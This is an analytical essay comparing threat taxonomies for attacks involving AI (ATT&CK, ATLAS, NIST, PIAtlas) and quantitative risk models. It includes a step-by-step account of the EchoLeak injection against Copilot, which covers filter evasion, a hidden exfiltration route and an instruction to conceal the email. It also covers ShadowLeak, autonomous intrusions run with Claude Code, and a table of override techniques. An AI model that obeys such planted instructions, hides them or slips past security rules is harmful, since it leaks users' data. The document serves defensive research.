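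The clearest example is GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a state-sponsored espionage group whose campaign it disrupted and reported in November 2025. The group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary tools for testing network security. The model ran commands, exploited vulnerabilities, stole passwords and chose its next steps, and people stepped in at only a few points. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

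GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100. Its ATT&CK record lists 30 techniques across 13 tactics, which is nearly twice the median but about the same as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Several low-risk accounts had more than 30. An analyst with only the technique lists could not have picked out the most dangerous group in the collection.

Which techniques an account used was more informative than how many it used. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Stealing stored passwords and planting web shells, which let an intruder control a hacked web server, were also several times more common among the highest-risk accounts. A label can therefore give some indication of danger if it refers to work inside a victim's network.

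### Weaknesses in the study

The perfect fit between the observations and ATT&CK is weak evidence for the matrix. Because Anthropic left out accounts that it couldn't map in enough detail, any that fitted badly may never have entered the study. The method also counted only the techniques in each summary as observations, which would exclude other features of the attack, such as the model choosing its own targets. This is why Guru and colleagues can report that every observation fitted ATT&CK and also that ATT&CK has no entry for the behaviour that made GTG-1002 so dangerous.

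A fairer test would begin with a random sample of banned accounts. Two analysts would describe everything important about each attack before looking at the matrix, then count what did not fit any of its categories. This would also show how often the analysts agreed, which the study does not report.

The correlation of 0.27 may understate how well the number of techniques tracks danger in a wider population. The number in a record depends partly on how long the user kept the account and how thoroughly somebody summarised it. If Anthropic quickly banned a dangerous user, his list would be short. Such errors usually weaken a correlation, as does leaving out harmless users.

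The risk score is Anthropic's own, and no outside measure of harm confirms it. When Guru and colleagues removed one component, technical sophistication, the top six accounts stayed in the same order and the overall ranking changed very little. That test doesn't show that a score of 80 means more harm than a score of 40. Their framework also scores individual techniques, so the high scores for lateral movement may partly reflect a decision to treat it as serious.

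Expert judgements of risk can differ considerably from estimates based on incident records. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared OWASP's expert ranking of AI risks with a ranking based on incidents and found a weighted κ of 0.20. The 90% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement may have been no better than chance. Anthropic could test its score in a similar way if it learned how much harm each account's attacks had done to the victims.

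Despite these problems, the GTG-1002 example doesn't depend much on the exact score, because few people would dispute that a group using a largely autonomous agent to break into several governments is more dangerous than someone asking a chatbot for 30 unrelated scripts.

### A missing entry or a missing connection

Anthropic explains this by saying that ATT&CK lacks some entries. It wants new categories that cut across the existing ones, for behaviour such as an AI system running a whole attack or choosing targets by itself, and it is discussing the idea with MITRE. MITRE's October release showed that it can make such additions.

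If missing entries are the only problem, adding them should fix it. Analysts who relabelled the 832 accounts would then give the new labels to GTG-1002 but to few of the medium-risk accounts with similar lists. The labels would also keep distinguishing dangerous attackers in later years, as different groups took up the same methods.

The other explanation is that no list of techniques can record how an attacker combines them. Suppose two criminals each use Claude for phishing, password theft, lateral movement and exfiltration. One asks for four scripts over several months and struggles to run them. The other builds a system in which the result of each step starts the next, and it attacks 50 companies in a night. Both get the same four labels. A fifth label for autonomous operation would separate these two, but it would not distinguish a system that attacks 50 companies from one that gets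 stuck after the first.

On this view, attacks with identical lists of techniques would still differ widely in harm, even if the lists included new entries. A record of the order and speed of the steps, and of which decisions the model made, would predict harm better than a longer list. New labels would also become less informative as the methods spread. This has already happened with the choice of software, since 80% of the accounts in Anthropic's study used Claude Code, and users of the different interfaces had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. An entry for autonomous operation would still be useful, just as ATT&CK needs an entry for phishing, but it would soon apply to harmless beginners as well as spies.

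MITRE's work on detection gives some support to the second explanation. Cunningham and Feffer (2026), in *Context to Confidence*, set out to score how useful computer logs are for detecting ambiguous techniques. They first considered one technique at a time but found that this "did not reflect how attackers actually operate". They then grouped techniques that serve the same objective, such as controlling a hacked machine through legitimate services.

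For lateral movement, though, a single label did go with higher risk. Both explanations can be partly right, and GTG-1002 is only one case. To compare the explanations, researchers would need many attacks with similar technique lists and a measure of harm that doesn't come from the labels, such as the number of organisations the attacker broke into. They could then test whether adding MITRE's new entries predicted that number better than adding the order and timing of the steps.

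## Other classifications, and how to record probability beside a tactic

Several classifications sort attacks on AI by what the attacker controls, how the attacker constructs the text or which defence the attack bypasses, rather than by tactic. EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a good case for comparing these classifications because its steps are public.

### How EchoLeak worked

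Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security, a start-up, found that an outsider could steal some of that material by sending a single email. Fortune (2025) reported the flaw as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning that the victim didn't have to click on anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, pieced the attack together from public reports:

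1. The attacker emails an employee. The text contains instructions for Copilot but reads like a business request to a person, so Microsoft's filter for planted instructions lets it through.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the email and adds an image to its answer, with confidential data in the image's web address. Copilot's software normally removed outside links, but it missed this one because the email asked for a less common link format.
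4. The employee's program loads the image automatically. A security rule blocks images from unknown sites, so the address goes through a Microsoft Teams service that the rule allows. That service contacts the attacker's server, and the data appears in his log.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have noticed a broken image at most.

Aim Security reported the problem in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the details became public in June. Microsoft knew of no real attack that had used it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection to take data from an AI product in use. Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of a trick already seen in a dozen products. The earlier trick sent data out when someone clicked a link, but EchoLeak worked without a click.

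### NIST sorts by what the attacker wants, controls and knows

NIST's draft taxonomy of November 2026, by Hamin and four co-authors, is open for comment until 18 December. It classifies attacks by type of machine learning, stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on agents and has a new index of attacks on them, so that other documents can refer to a specific attack. The draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier editions used "AI".

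EchoLeak belongs to the deployment stage of the life cycle, because the attacker didn't touch the model's training. The attacker's goal was to breach privacy, and the main capability was control of something the model would read, in this case an email. The attacker needed to know how Copilot treated links and images, but not the model's weights.

Capability is the most useful of these headings for a defender. A bank that lets outsiders send text to its assistant but restricts access to its training data can prioritize defenses against indirect injection over defenses against poisoning. ATLAS covers both attacks but doesn't sort them by what the attacker must control. According to the OECD, the 2025 edition of the taxonomy also paired each category of attack with mitigations and assessed their limits, so readers are less likely to assume that a mitigation fully solves the problem.

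The taxonomy doesn't record how an attack unfolds. EchoLeak and the theft of the manufacturer's customer list would get almost the same entry, since both are privacy attacks on a deployed system by someone who controls an email. But the data left in different ways. The manufacturer's assistant sent it in a message, while Copilot only wrote an answer, and the employee's own program then sent the data out.

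### PIAtlas sorts by how the attacker builds the text

PIAtlas, the taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis introduced in *SoK*, covers only prompt injection. It starts from a fixed request, such as emailing the notes of a meeting to an outside address, and asks what else in the text an attacker could change to make the model comply. There are six classes:

| Class | What the attacker changes | Example |
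|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Telling the model to ignore earlier instructions |
| Structural spoofing | Where the text seems to come from | Formatting it like a system message |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read it | Writing the request in code |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Claiming that a manager has approved it |
| Scenario framing | The situation | Saying that this is only a test environment |
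| Output coercion | The form of the answer | Forbidding the model to refuse |

One attack can belong to several classes. Damianakis and Psounis classify EchoLeak as instruction manipulation because the attacker addresses the instructions to a human reader and presents them as routine steps. They also classify it as social engineering because the attacker asks Copilot not to mention the email "for compliance."

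PIAtlas deliberately leaves out how the text reaches the model, what the attacker wants, and how the attacker found wording that works. It therefore has no entry for the image, the link format or the Teams service, which are the parts of EchoLeak that let the data out without a click. PIAtlas maps 13 publicly disclosed attacks in this way and acknowledges that in many of them the decisive trick was in the delivery.

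*SoK* also applies the six classes to the ATLAS entries on language models and agents. Only three techniques describe how an attack is constructed: hiding a prompt by encoding it, delaying an instruction until something triggers it, and forging a document in the database a model searches. Most of the others describe how an attack is delivered, its goal or a stage in the life cycle. "Indirect", for example, describes where a prompt came from, and "jailbreak" mainly describes what the attacker wants.

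This mixture is a weakness for anyone testing a filter, because a company can record that it tested indirect injection without recording whether any of the test emails used a fake system message. The mixture matters less to an analyst investigating a leak, who needs to know the route and the purpose before the wording.

PIAtlas is more informative about what tests leave out. Damianakis and Psounis used an AI model to label attack templates from 13 benchmarks and from a public competition, LLMail-Inject, in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defences:

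| Class | Share of benchmark templates | Share of competition templates |
|---|---|---|
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% |

One author checked 300 labels, and correcting for the errors he found lowers the competition's figures for obfuscation and social engineering to 63% and 59%. The gap stays almost the same. A defence that does well on the benchmarks may therefore have been tested against few of the methods that attackers use once they face a defence. This evidence comes from only one competition, and the popular methods weren't necessarily successful, since just 1.4% of the distinct entries achieved their aim.

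### EchoLeak under three schemes

The ATLAS and NIST entries below are illustrations based on each scheme's categories, not official records. The NIST entry uses the categories from the March 2025 edition (NIST, 2025).

| Scheme | Entry for EchoLeak | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect, then LLM Response Rendering, under Exfiltration | How the email got past the filter |
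| NIST | Deployment stage; privacy compromise; control of a resource the model reads; indirect prompt injection | How the data left |
| PIAtlas | Instruction manipulation and social engineering | The route in, the purpose and the route out |

ATLAS does well in this comparison because its LLM Response Rendering technique covers this case, in which private data leaked when a program displayed the model's answer.

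The distinction is useful because a very similar attack left different traces. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, in which hidden text in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search the user's inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. The request came from the service's own computers, so the victim's employer might have had no record of it. In ATLAS, this would fall under Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, while the NIST entry could stay the same.

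None of the three schemes separates EchoLeak's probabilistic steps from its deterministic ones. Copilot might not have retrieved the email or obeyed it. But once Copilot had written the image address, the Teams service would forward the request every time until someone closed that route.

### An audit of 507 attack types

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) built a different kind of matrix in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* to find out what benchmarks test. Its four rows are the attacker's goals: bypassing safety training, hijacking systems and tools, stealing information, and disrupting a service. Its six columns are techniques, each defined by the defence it gets past. For instance, obfuscation gets past input filters, and indirect injection crosses the boundary between trusted and untrusted sources.

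To fill the 24 cells, Iyer and colleagues had an AI model extract attacks from 932 papers and sorted the results into 401 types. They also added 106 placeholder types for attacks that seemed possible or that other security literature described, bringing the total to 507.

They then placed three well-known benchmarks in the matrix. HarmBench covers four cells, all for bypassing safety training. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, for indirect injection. Together, the three benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 cells, or 25%. None of them tests service disruption, although published attacks have made models produce 46 times as many tokens as normal, which can run up a large bill.

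The 25% figure gives every cell equal weight. Iyer and colleagues also report that the six cells contain about 80% of the attack types, because researchers have concentrated on the same areas as the benchmarks. A company could describe the same tests as covering a quarter of the matrix or four-fifths of known attack types. Neither figure measures risk, since the number of types in a cell reflects what people have published rather than what criminals do.

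EchoLeak shows a weakness in this matrix. It fits best in the cell for stealing information through indirect injection, but that cell contains no attack types, even though two benchmarks test that combination. Iyer and colleagues put nearly all indirect injections under hijacking. One of their placeholders is an injection through a calendar invitation, which Nassi, Cohen and Yair had already demonstrated in 2025.

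An empty cell can therefore mean that something is missing from the collection or filed elsewhere. Iyer and colleagues checked another survey's references and found only eight of its 26 relevant papers in their own collection. They report that their taxonomy still included the techniques from the other 18 because papers in the collection had cited them.

Two people who independently sorted 115 of the attacks chose the same cell 86% of the time. That is good agreement for 24 cells, but they were sorting attacks that somebody had already identified and described.

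### Can named techniques cover attacks in ordinary language?

Nobody can list every possible prompt. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the number of different texts of 50 tokens is

100,000⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰

which is far more than anyone could test. Most of these texts are gibberish, but an attacker can still phrase a sensible request in an enormous number of ways.

A technique doesn't have to list every wording of an attack, because it names a method that many wordings share. For example, ATT&CK's Phishing entry covers forged emails that nobody has written yet. The more useful questions are whether people will keep inventing new methods, and whether we can learn about the other wordings by testing a few.

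The audit gives mixed evidence on new methods. Many attacks that seem new are known ones renamed. One attack, which uses an optimisation program to find a string of characters that defeats a model's refusals, appears under 29 names in 376 papers. But after an early peak in 2023, the share of reported attacks that added something new to the taxonomy levelled off at about 18%. If the taxonomy were nearly complete, that share should have kept falling. Iyer and colleagues treat the figure with caution because their software was more likely to miss little-known attacks.

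They also cover the field partly through broad entries. Sixty of the types each contain at least ten distinct attacks, and the largest, for altered images, contains 126. An organisation that tested one of those 126 could claim to have tested the type.

Damianakis and Psounis make a stronger case for completeness. They examined 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that required adding a seventh class to their six. Of those categories, 779 fitted at least one of the six classes, and the other 709 described something other than construction.

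The scheme has a place for every attack, but this is easy to achieve because its rules count even a plain command as instruction manipulation. Any text that gives the model an instruction has a class, and 99% of the benchmark templates are labelled instruction manipulation.

They don't claim to have proved that six classes are enough. They would add a seventh if attacks worked through a part of the text that the six don't cover, recurred in at least three independent public sources and needed a different defence. The last condition resembles the rule ATT&CK's editors use to decide whether to split a technique. Similarly, a reader's comment on Schneier on Security (2025) quotes NIST's 2025 edition as saying that the taxonomy and definitions are "not intended to be exhaustive".

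The question about testing is harder to answer with any list of techniques. Damianakis and Psounis suspect that attacks built the same way lie close together, so a tester who explores one region learns about all of it. To check this, they used a language model to turn 4,663 attack templates into points in space, then grouped nearby points into ten clusters.

Within one benchmark, two templates that used the same techniques fell into the same cluster 98% of the time, compared with 39% for templates that used different ones. Across benchmarks, templates with the same techniques shared a cluster only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for pairs chosen at random. The clusters seem to reflect each benchmark's writing style at least as much as its techniques.

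This measures how similar texts look to one model, not whether the same defence stops them. But it gives no reason to assume that a filter that blocks one benchmark's fake system messages will block another's, and Maiorano's filter lost most of its apparent coverage when he used a larger set of attacks. Testers can use technique names to organise their tests, but they still have to run the tests to find out what a defence blocks.

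### Success probabilities for ATT&CK steps

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, attach numbers to ATT&CK directly. They want to estimate how much more damage criminals do when they use AI. For each of nine kinds of attack, they choose the ATT&CK tactics the attacker needs and estimate his chance of getting through them. Expected damage in a year is then

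number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 groups each make ten attempts a year. An attempt has three steps, with success chances of 50%, 40% and 25%, so 5% of attempts succeed. That makes ten successful attacks a year, and at £200,000 each the expected annual damage is £2 million. If AI-written emails raise the first step's success chance to 70%, the damage rises to £2.8 million. If AI also lets each group make twice as many attempts, it reaches £5.6 million.

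A coverage map would look the same in all three situations. The calculation also helps a defender choose between measures, since halving any one of the four factors halves the expected damage.

Finding the numbers is the difficult part. Murray and colleagues first estimate the risk without AI from threat reports, past cases and expert review. They then ask how each factor would change as AI systems improve on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine security experts estimated these changes for one of the nine scenarios, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Murray and colleagues also had language models play the part of experts to estimate many more factors.

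Each expert gives a range of values. A computer draws one value from each range, calculates the total loss, and repeats this many times. The results form a spread of possible losses, which shows how uncertain the total is.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The language models gave probabilities close to the experts' but often predicted smaller increases in the quantities. Murray and colleagues publish their figures mainly so that others can see where they disagree, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

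The method assumes that benchmark scores track how much AI helps real criminals, and that the chosen steps describe how those criminals work. Its probabilities are for attacks on ordinary networks by people using AI, so they can't be copied into ATLAS.

The structure could be adapted to EchoLeak by recording the chances that the email passes the filter, that Copilot retrieves it, and that Copilot follows the email's instructions. These chances aren't independent, because the same text affects all three. Wording bland enough to pass the filter may also be less likely to make Copilot follow the instructions. A tester would have to measure how often Copilot follows the instructions in emails that got through, instead of multiplying averages from separate tests. Murray and colleagues represent their scenarios as Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the chance of one event can depend on others,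 so their diagrams could include these chances once someone had measured them.

### Feasibility and setting in FRAME

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, deal with attacks on machine-learning systems themselves. They designed FRAME for someone who knows the system well but isn't an expert in attacks on AI. It combines three kinds of information:

- The owner fills in a questionnaire about the system, with one kind of attacker in mind, such as a customer or an employee. Answers about security and possible harm become numbers from 0 to 1.
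- A table prepared with experts links each attack to the conditions it needs and the harm it can do.
- A dataset of published experiments supplies success rates for similar attacks on similar systems.

The software then calculates a risk score for each attack and ranks the attacks.

Suppose a company filters email with a machine-learning model. An outsider can easily send the filter a message, so the company might enter 0.9 for the outsider's ability to alter the model's inputs and 0.1 for the outsider's ability to alter its training data. For an employee who maintains the training data, the second number might be 0.8. These values are invented. Evasion would probably rank above poisoning for the outsider and below it for the employee, although ATLAS lists the same two techniques in both cases.

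FRAME thus accounts for the setting and the attacker, which a matrix leaves out. Its weakest assumption is that a published success rate carries over to another system. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to show that a defence's published figure can be badly wrong. A dataset of published attacks may also over-represent successful ones, because failures are harder to publish.

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real applications, including an email security system, and report that its results agreed closely with experts' views. This is evidence that FRAME can stand in for an expert's judgement, but not that the attacks it ranks highest would succeed most often.

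### What an EchoLeak record still needs

Public accounts of EchoLeak describe the method in detail but give almost no information about how often it succeeds. Reddy and Gujral did not reproduce the attack, so they have no success rate to report. They include a table marking which of eight defences should stop each part of the attack. They call the table theoretical, but they also say its ticks mean full coverage "in our tests", although they ran no tests. A reader could easily mistake the table for measured results.

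The middle column below gives what is known about the real attack. The right-hand column is an invented example of what a company might record after testing its own assistant:

| Field | EchoLeak, from public accounts | Invented test record |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2025; no model version given | Assistant 4.2, tested on 1 March |
| Defence | Filter for planted instructions, removal of links, limits on images | The same three |
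| Attempts | Not given | Ten emails to each of 20 test mailboxes, reworded after each failure |
| Success rate | Not given | 12 of 200 emails; 5 of 20 mailboxes |
| Harm | Severity of 9.3 or 7.5 out of 10; no known victims | Dummy files reached an outside server |

The harm field needs to record both possible and actual damage. Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Both scores describe how serious an attack could be, so the field also needs to record that nobody is known to have suffered one.

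The company should also record the steps separately. Suppose it closes the route through the Teams service and repeats its test, again with invented results:

| Result | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant put private data in an image address | 12 of 200 | 11 of 200 |
| The data reached the outside server | 12 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

The model is about as easy to fool as before, but the data no longer gets out by this route. Recording only a success rate of zero would hide the first fact, and the company might be surprised when an attacker found another way out. It would also make the wrong test look urgent after an update. A new model could raise or lower the 11 of 200, but the block on the Teams route should hold until somebody changes that software.

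A company can put such a record beside the ATLAS number for indirect prompt injection, AML.T0051.001, without changing the matrix. If a second company files its tests under the same number and gets 60 of 200, the two can compare model, defence and attempts to find out why their results differ.
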